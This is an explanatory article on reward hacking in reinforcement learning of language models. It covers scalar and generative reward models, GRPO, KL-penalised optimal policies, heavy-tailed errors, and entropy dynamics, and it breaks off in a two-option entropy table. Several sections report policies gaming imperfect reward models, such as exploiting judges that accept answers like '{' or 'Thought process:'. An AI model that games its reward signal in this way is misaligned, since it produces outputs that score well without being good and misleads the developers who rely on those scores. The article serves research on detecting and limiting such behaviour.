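# Reward hacking and training instability under scalar and generative reward models

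## Reward models and the training loop

Reward hacking occurs when a language model learns to produce answers that score highly without being good. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning late in the training process. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more answers like the highly rated ones. For a sum or a piece of code, the scoring procedure can be a program that checks the result. No program can check whether an essay is good or advice is helpful, so developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and training reinforces an answer that scores well by mistake as strongly as one that deserves its score.

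*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a case of reward hacking in a language model trained against a reward model for helpfulness. During training, the reward rose while the language model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributed this to biases in the reward model. DeepSeek built that reward model to judge helpfulness, not programs, so the decline shows damage to a related skill but does not show how much the answers to ordinary requests got worse.

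Reward models come in two main kinds. A scalar reward model assigns each response a single real number. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that outputs a verdict or score as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which kind is harder to exploit, and interpreting them requires knowing how each kind produces its reward and how the training algorithm uses it.

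### The loop

The language model under training is called the policy. In each pass through the loop, the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset and the policy samples one or more responses to it. The reward model takes the prompt with each response and returns a score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developers want. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the next pass starts from the changed policy.

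Repeated passes through the training loop can reinforce even a rare flaw. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses in total. That run used rule-based checks, but it illustrates the scale of training. At that scale, a flaw that appears in one out of ten thousand responses would appear about 500 times, and each time the algorithm would make similar responses a little more likely.

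In the usual arrangement the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. It learned from responses that earlier models or people wrote, and the policy gradually writes things unlike them. Trainers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give the common objective as

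$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at that word is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two distributions agree.

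### Scalar reward models

Developers make a scalar reward model by adding a small linear layer, the output head, to a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which the head converts the network's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number.

The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such labels to scores. It assigns each item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing through gives

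$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the model scores one response at 2.0 and the other at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82. The model thus puts the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response at 82%.

Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

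$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. In the example the loss is 0.20 if the label agrees with the scores. If the annotator in fact preferred the response that scored 0.5, the loss is 1.70, and the update pulls the two scores towards each other and then past each other.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same label equally well, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and no fixed score marks a good answer. Mahan and colleagues note that this leaves the reward under-constrained and can make the later reinforcement learning harder, which is why some earlier systems subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

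A language model can judge the pairs instead of people. For the helpfulness model whose score climbed in the Codeforces plot, DeepSeek had another of its language models compare the responses. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The engineers kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough margin, choosing them so that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths. A scalar model can also be trained without pairs. DeepSeek trained its safety model on single responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

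### Generative reward models

Two papers from 2024 introduced the trained generative reward model in the form that later work builds on. One of them, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024), trained a language model to check solutions to mathematics problems. The prompt contains a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the model is trained to continue with the right word. The solution's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". The model needs no numerical head, since a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token.

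They then trained a version that writes a step-by-step check before judging whether the solution is correct. In one of their examples, a word problem about streaming services prices two of them at $10 each, and the solution overlooks the word "each". A verifier with a numerical head scored this wrong solution at 0.999. The reasoning verifier worked through the prices, found the bad step and scored it at 0.0015. They chose this example to show the benefit of the written check, and they used the verifiers to pick the best of many finished solutions rather than to train a policy.

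Mahan and colleagues used preferences instead of correctness. Their judge reads a prompt and two responses and outputs a token indicating the better response. The training loss is the standard one for language models, the negative log probability of the labelled token. The labels give only the verdict, so for the reasoning version the researchers had the model write its own arguments and trained it on those that ended in the right verdict. In another variant, they also used arguments that ended in the wrong verdict as examples to avoid.

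Both papers use the name GenRM for their method, but one model scores a single solution and the other compares two responses. Below, an answer-only judge is a generative reward model that outputs its verdict directly, and a reasoning judge is one that writes out its reasoning first.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

The training algorithm needs a number for each response, but a judge produces text. Researchers get a number from the judge in several ways, and the choice of method affects how finely the reward separates responses.

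The simplest way to get a reward from a generative model is to ask it for a score and have a program extract the score from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes principles for the case at hand, critiques the responses against them and gives each response an integer from 1 to 10. Many responses tie because there are only ten possible scores, so the researchers also run the judge several times and add up the scores. Eight runs give totals from 8 to 80. A scalar model gains nothing from repeated runs because it returns the same number each time.

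The probability of a token, as in Zhang and colleagues' verifier, gives a continuous reward from one reading. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses as its reward the confidence of a verifier that compares the policy's response with a reference answer. The method works less well with judges that reason before giving a verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RRC* that these judges' probabilities often collapse. A likely cause is that the written argument has already settled the verdict. After a paragraph that concludes in favour of response A, almost any language model will put nearly all its probability on "A", whether the case was close or clear.

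An expected score combines the two methods. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the expected score is 7.1. Using only the most probable score would give 7 and lose the difference between this response and one with an expected score of 6.8. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for yes-or-no verdicts by sampling up to 32 written checks of the same solution and averaging the probability of "Yes" across them. This recovers some of the gradation lost with a single piece of reasoning, but takes up to 32 times as much compute.

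A judge that compares two responses needs something to compare with. One option is a reference answer, and the reward is then a win or a loss, or the probability of a win. Mahan and colleagues show how this relates to the scalar case. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of beating the reference answer equal the difference between the two scores:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})}{1 - P(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

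A judge that gives a response an 82% chance of beating the reference answer therefore produces the same reward, 1.5, as a scalar model that scores the response 2.0 and the reference 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe a common variant in which the opponent is the policy's own most probable response, so the opponent changes as the policy does. Their own method compares the sampled responses with each other, or with a few fixed "anchor" responses, and rewards each sampled response by its number of wins instead of a probability. Judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the method breaks such cycles by overruling the preferences with the least support across repeated judgements.

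In mathematics, the reference answer is a known solution, and the verdict is whether the response matches it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first compare the two with hand-written rules and use a language model only when the rules find no match. Rules alone miss correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

Some training methods can use a comparison without turning it into a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, sampled two stories from the policy for each prompt and had a judge pick the better one. Online direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Because a judge may favour whichever response comes first, they ran each comparison in both orders and discarded pairs where the two verdicts disagreed.

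### Three separate choices

Choosing between a scalar and a generative reward model involves at least three decisions: whether the model outputs text or a number from a head, whether it reasons in writing before it judges, and whether it scores each response separately (pointwise) or chooses between two (pairwise). Most combinations exist. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists models with numerical heads that take a pair as input, and Liu and colleagues use "semi-scalar" for models that write a critique and also produce a scalar value.

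| Reward model | Output | Written reasoning | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry model (Lambert) | number | no | pointwise |
| Numerical head over two responses (Zhong and colleagues) | number | no | pairwise |
| Semi-scalar model (Liu and colleagues) | number and critique | yes | varies |
| Direct verifier (Zhang and colleagues) | text | no | pointwise |
| Step-by-step verifier (Zhang and colleagues) | text | yes | pointwise |
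| GenRM (Mahan and colleagues) | text | no | pairwise |
| CoT-GenRM (Mahan and colleagues) | text | yes | pairwise |
| DeepSeek-GRM (Liu and colleagues) | text | yes | pointwise |

The last column describes how each model is used, which can differ from how it is trained. A Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of responses but scores one response at a time. DeepSeek-GRM can take several responses as input at once, but it still counts as pointwise because it gives each response its own score.

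Experiments on reward models often change more than one thing at once. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model from the same small language model on the same preference data, but only the generative model reasons and compares pairs. A gap between the two could therefore come from the output format, the reasoning or the pairwise comparison. Raychev and colleagues used only generative judges that compare pairs, in five sizes, and varied whether the judges reasoned. But the training method also differed, because they trained the answer-only judges to imitate the correct verdict and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. They say that their study compares two training recipes and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

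The term "discriminative" is also used inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the survey all use it for a model with a numerical head. Huang and colleagues apply it to xVerify, a language model that outputs its judgement directly, and keep "generative" for verifiers that reason first. In the terms above, xVerify is an answer-only judge, so their findings about "discriminative" verifiers are not about scalar reward models.

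### The GRPO update

Many of the training runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is often as large as the policy. GRPO takes the expectation from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ has the advantage

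$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses have rewards of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. The update makes the first response more probable and the two weak ones less probable, while the reward doesn't push the third either way. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't affect its quality. Because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, small differences in reward can produce large advantages.

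The policy then changes so as to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current policy divided by the token's probability when it was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ for a good token or lower it below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, which limits how far one batch of scores can move the policy. DeepSeek's engineers found that many tokens stop contributing to the update when $\varepsilon$ is low, and that training can become unstable when it is high.

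GRPO puts the KL term in the objective itself, whereas the PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward. The term's weight, $\beta$, varies widely between runs. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. The *DeepSeek-R1* stage also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent copy and the model could move away from its starting point in stages. Reported KL divergences are comparable between two runs only if both are measured from the same reference point.

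### Telling improvement from exploitation

Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It is $-\sum p \log p$ over the possible tokens, averaged over positions in the responses. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, and if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. When entropy is low, the policy writes nearly the same response every time, so it explores few alternatives. Unlike KL divergence, entropy doesn't depend on a reference policy, so a policy can move far from its starting point and still produce varied responses.

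Neither quantity shows whether the responses are getting better, and neither does the proxy reward. Researchers therefore use a gold scorer, a separate model or check that they treat as the truth and do not use to score the policy's training responses. Huang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the policy's answers match the known solutions. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

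Creative writing has no known correct answers, so Raychev and colleagues used a learned judge as their gold scorer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels, then had it relabel further pairs to train the smaller judges that supplied the proxy reward. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Those stories were written by people, and the researchers caution that the result does not establish that the gold judge can reliably assess stories a policy writes after long training. A gap between proxy and gold scores in their runs shows that the policy has found something the small judge scores highly and the large one does not. A weakness shared by both judges could still go undetected because it would produce no gap.

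Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. It begins when the policy learns to produce the kind of response that the reward model overrates. Every reward model makes some errors, but random errors mostly add noise and do not by themselves amount to hacking.

That is also why researchers distinguish a reward model's behaviour during policy training from its static accuracy, the share of labels it matches on a fixed test set. Static accuracy is easy to measure, and most papers on reward models report it. Mahan and colleagues found that an untrained judge based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched 52% of preference labels when it answered directly, barely better than chance, and 68% when it reasoned first. After training, the scalar model, the answer-only judge and the best reasoning judge all reached 73% to 74% on data like their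 training data. The responses in such a test set come from people or earlier models, and none were written to score well on the reward model being tested. A policy in training produces new responses at every step, and the update favours those that the reward model overrates.

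## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong

When a reward model overrates a response, how much training favours that response depends on how often the starting policy produces it, how far its score exceeds those of other responses, and how heavily the trainer penalises departures from the starting policy. A short calculation gives the exact relationship for the standard objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy.

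### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the starting probability of response $y$. Multiply each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

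$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that reaches the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity and notes that physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution. The result requires $Z$ to be finite, which always holds if the reward has an upper limit.

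If one response scores higher than another by $\Delta$, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, regardless of their true quality. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, even if one is better.

In practice, training can fail to reach $\pi^*$ because it stops after a finite number of steps and because the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the second problem with very small models that predict each symbol from the one before it. After training with a pass-or-fail reward, almost all outputs passed, but policy entropy fell towards zero. $\pi^*$ would have kept the passing outputs in their original proportions.

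### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose the starting policy writes a flawed response with probability 0.001. The reward model scores it 8 and every ordinary response 1. At β = 1, the flawed response has weight 0.001 × e⁸, or 2.98, and the ordinary ones together have weight 0.999 × e¹, or 2.72. The optimal policy therefore writes the flawed response 52% of the time. The average proxy reward rises from about 1.0 to 4.7, and the KL divergence is 2.9.

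Now suppose that rewards cannot exceed 1, so the flawed response scores 1 and the ordinary ones 0.5.

| β | Flawed share, scores 8 and 1 | Flawed share, scores 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The flaw appears in half of the policy's responses when the score gap divided by β equals ln 999, or about 6.9. With a gap of 7 this happens at β ≈ 1, and with a gap of 0.5 at β ≈ 0.07. Bounding the reward therefore slows the flaw's spread but doesn't prevent it, and a trainer who lowers β to learn faster from small rewards also brings the flaw back. Rarity gives little protection, because a flaw ten times rarer would need a gap of only 9.2β instead of 6.9β to become as common.

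A reward ceiling that flattens only the extreme scores does more than shrink the scale. If good answers already score the maximum of 1, a flawed answer can't outscore them, though it can still outscore mediocre ones.

Whether a reward is bounded depends on how the trainer computes it. A scalar reward model's output head has no built-in limit, but passing its score through a logistic function bounds it. A judge's token probability lies between 0 and 1. Converting a pairwise judge's probability that an answer beats a reference into log-odds makes it comparable to a scalar score, but also makes it unbounded. A win probability of 0.999 becomes a reward of 6.9, and 0.999999 becomes 13.8.

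GRPO weakens the distinction further because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. In a group of eight, a response that scores 8 while the other seven score 1 has an advantage of 2.65, the same as one that scores 1 while the other seven score 0.5. This is the highest advantage any response in a group of eight can have, however extreme its score. The table therefore describes the stated objective rather than GRPO's update, which depends less on the size of the gap and more on how often the flaw occurs.

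### Errors that ordinary samples miss

A scalar reward model can acquire such an error by chance from its training labels. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a response whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of comparisons. If a bad response appears only once and happens to win, the data contain no other evidence about it. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) constructs a case with three possible responses in which the best one makes up more than half of the data. Several common training methods still have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not prevent the loss. The proof concerns methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset, so it does not describe how an online run would exploit the error.

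For language models used as judges, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the damage from a judge's errors. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the judge's reward and $\rho$ the distribution of the responses that experts label to check the judge. In the notation used here, the loss in the KL-regularised objective from optimising $r$ instead of $h$ is at most

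$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \times C \times \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h - r)$$

The variance measures the judge's error on the checked responses. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest factor by which any response is more common than it was in the check, either in the optimised policy or in the policies between it and the truly best policy.

In the worked example, suppose the flawed response deserves a score of 0 and the ordinary ones deserve 1. The judge is then wrong by 8 points on one response in a thousand, so the variance of its error on samples from the starting policy is only 0.064. But optimisation makes that response 523 times as common. The bound is about 17, while the actual loss is 3.4. Although the bound is loose, it separates the judge's error on the starting policy's samples, which a test set measures, from the shift caused by optimisation, which it doesn't.

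Adding expert labels helps little if the labelled responses are sampled from the starting policy. In the paper's simplified model, many different bad responses share a small total probability, and each label corrects the judge only on the response it covers. With 100 bad responses sharing a probability of 0.001, the theorem implies that even 71,000 labels would very probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,500 would suffice if the sample deliberately included more of the rare responses. A real judge might generalise from one corrected error to similar ones, which would lower both numbers. The bound is the same whether the reward comes from generated text or a numerical head.

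### Heavy-tailed errors

The worked example has one flawed response with a fixed score, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a reward model whose errors can be arbitrarily large. It defines the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and shows that the result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while one in which this probability falls as $1/x^3$ is heavy-tailed.

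Their first theorem shows that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more. If those responses originally had probability $\bar{F}(t)$, the KL divergence is approximately

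$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar{F}(t)}$$

For a gain of $c = 10$, the KL divergence depends on the tail as follows.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, tail $1/t^3$ | KL, tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires less divergence from the starting policy as the responses become more extreme, whereas with the light tail the required divergence stays near 10. The heavy-tailed policy almost always writes what the starting policy would have written and occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy has nearly the same true quality. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited reward and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle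 that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. They doubt, however, that real reward models meet the independence assumption. Without independence, the result can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model makes large errors only on responses of quality between −1 and 1. Nearly all the responses with very high scores then come from that range, so selecting for still higher scores cannot push quality past 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why experiments with gold scorers find that quality falls under long training even though reward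 models look light-tailed.

Their theorem also proves only that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training finds them. To check for heavy tails, the researchers used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 to the KL divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases.

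Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by deliberately making the tails heavy. They raised the scores of a small scalar reward model to powers of up to 10, keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result with GRPO. The transformation preserves the order of any two responses, so the reward model's static accuracy stays the same. Under a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed when the tails were heavy. In another experiment, a policy learned to produce token sequences that exploited a scalar reward model directly. The reward distribution grew a heavier tail during training, so light tails at the start do not guarantee light tails later. But this experiment gave the reward model raw token numbers without the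 prompt, so it was closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary training.

A judge that outputs a probability or an integer from 1 to 10 cannot produce the unlimited rewards that the theorem requires. A scalar model with bounded output can't either, though clipping introduces distortions of its own. The takeover in the earlier example can still happen with both, because it requires only a consistent error and a small enough β.

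### Why accurate rewards can teach badly

The theory so far concerns rewards that separate a bad response from the rest too strongly, but a reward can also separate responses too weakly. Suppose two reward models rank three equally likely responses in the correct order. The first gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variance of the scores is 0.107 for the first and 0.00007 for the second.

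This matters because basic policy-gradient training weights each response by how far its reward lies from the average. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the weights are close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

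$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The first reward model's variance is 1,600 times the second's, so the lower bound on training time is about 12 times as high for the second. The bound applies to true quality as well as the proxy reward. Another theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the inaccurate model gives a high score to one truly good response. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately.

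The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used a strong reward model as the gold scorer and put all rewards on a common scale. One of the reward models they tested was the gold scorer with its scores moved closer together, without changing their order.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold scorer, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
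| Gold scorer | 0.256 | 100% |
| Model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |

The squeezed gold scorer raised the gold score significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect model worked better than training on the gold scorer itself. Across the reward models, the gain in gold score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed scorer, which was designed to have perfect accuracy but little variance.

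High variance also speeds up exploitation of the reward model's errors. With enough training on an imperfect reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner when variance was high, and could fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not give the best gold score. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, but whether it improves depends on the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. Both variance and accuracy depend on the policy, so a reward model that suits one language model may give nearly the same reward to all of another's responses.

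GRPO changes part of this result because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. This restores the learning signal but also magnifies any noise of similar size in the scores. It doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are equal, because every advantage is then zero.

Exact ties in reward are rare with a scalar head but common with a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge accepts each response with probability 0.95, all eight responses in a group pass about 66% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Using the judge's token probabilities as the reward avoids exact ties, but they bunch near 0 and 1 when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Wang and colleagues argue that a useful reward must preserve the size of quality differences as well as their order, which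 counting wins or averaging repeated judgements can partly achieve. The variance of a generative model's rewards, like their range, therefore depends largely on how the trainer turns text into a number.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy may never exploit most of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the average bias during training. The bias term combines many biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and the definition doesn't predict which will grow.

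For judges that accept or reject an answer, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple predictor called exposure, which is the probability that the starting policy writes a flawed pattern multiplied by the probability that the judge accepts it. If one pattern appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about three rewards in a training step with 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one, so the policy should adopt the first pattern sooner even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

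In one study, researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with seven judges that compared its answers with reference answers. The judges' flaws included accepting answers that consisted only of "{" or "Thought process:". The untrained policy almost never wrote such answers (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers first taught it 14 flawed patterns at controlled rates. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Static accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, scoring 0.38 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.97. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), yet on hard problems the policy exploited that judge in all three runs and the earlier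 model in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response stands out more in a group where most fail, so GRPO gave a successful exploit about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Bounded verdicts did not limit this effect, because it comes from the group's standard deviation.

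These runs had no KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring responses, whatever their starting probabilities. Early frequency should therefore determine which flaw takes over first, but not which one lasts. Four further runs fit this pattern. In each, the researchers planted one common flaw and one rarer flaw that the judge accepted more often. The common flaw took over first in all four. In three of them, the rarer flaw had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy stopped writing the rarer flaw before it could spread.

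## How entropy, reward and length move during training

Developers usually can't directly see a flaw spreading through a policy's responses, so they watch the metrics that training software logs at each step: average reward, response length, policy entropy and often KL divergence. All of these change when a policy learns to exploit a reward model, but also when it learns something useful. Most detailed measurements of entropy come from mathematics and programming tasks in which a program checks the answer, so they show how entropy behaves when the reward is nearly correct.

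### Why entropy usually falls

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$, the entropy $H$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

The two expressions are equal because the average of $\log \pi(a)$ is $-H$. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine this with the training update. In an idealised version called the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A$, which gives

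$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely under the policy, and rises when it rewards rare ones. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability, but the general pattern is the same.

The researchers tested the formula by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves. Answers to which the policy assigned high probability tended to be correct, so the covariance stayed positive throughout and entropy kept falling. The effect was weaker on hard problems, where high probability was a less reliable sign of a correct answer. A small number of tokens had a large influence. At the first step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%.

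Other experiments support this account. *UloRL* (2025) attributes falling entropy to repeated training on tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with high probability. When the researchers left those tokens out of the update, entropy rose in all three models they tested.

The formula contains only probabilities and advantages, so it also applies to advantages from a learned reward model. Entropy will fall if high scores go to responses that are already likely under the policy, and rise if they go to unlikely ones, whether or not the scores are accurate.

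### A two-option example

Suppose a policy starts out giving its usual kind of answer 90% of the time and a new kind 10% of the time. The new kind earns a reward of 1 and the usual kind earns 0.

| Probability of the new kind | Entropy (nats) | Predicted change in entropy, divided by η |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | +0.198 |
| 30% | 0.611 | +0.178 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.611 | −0.178 |
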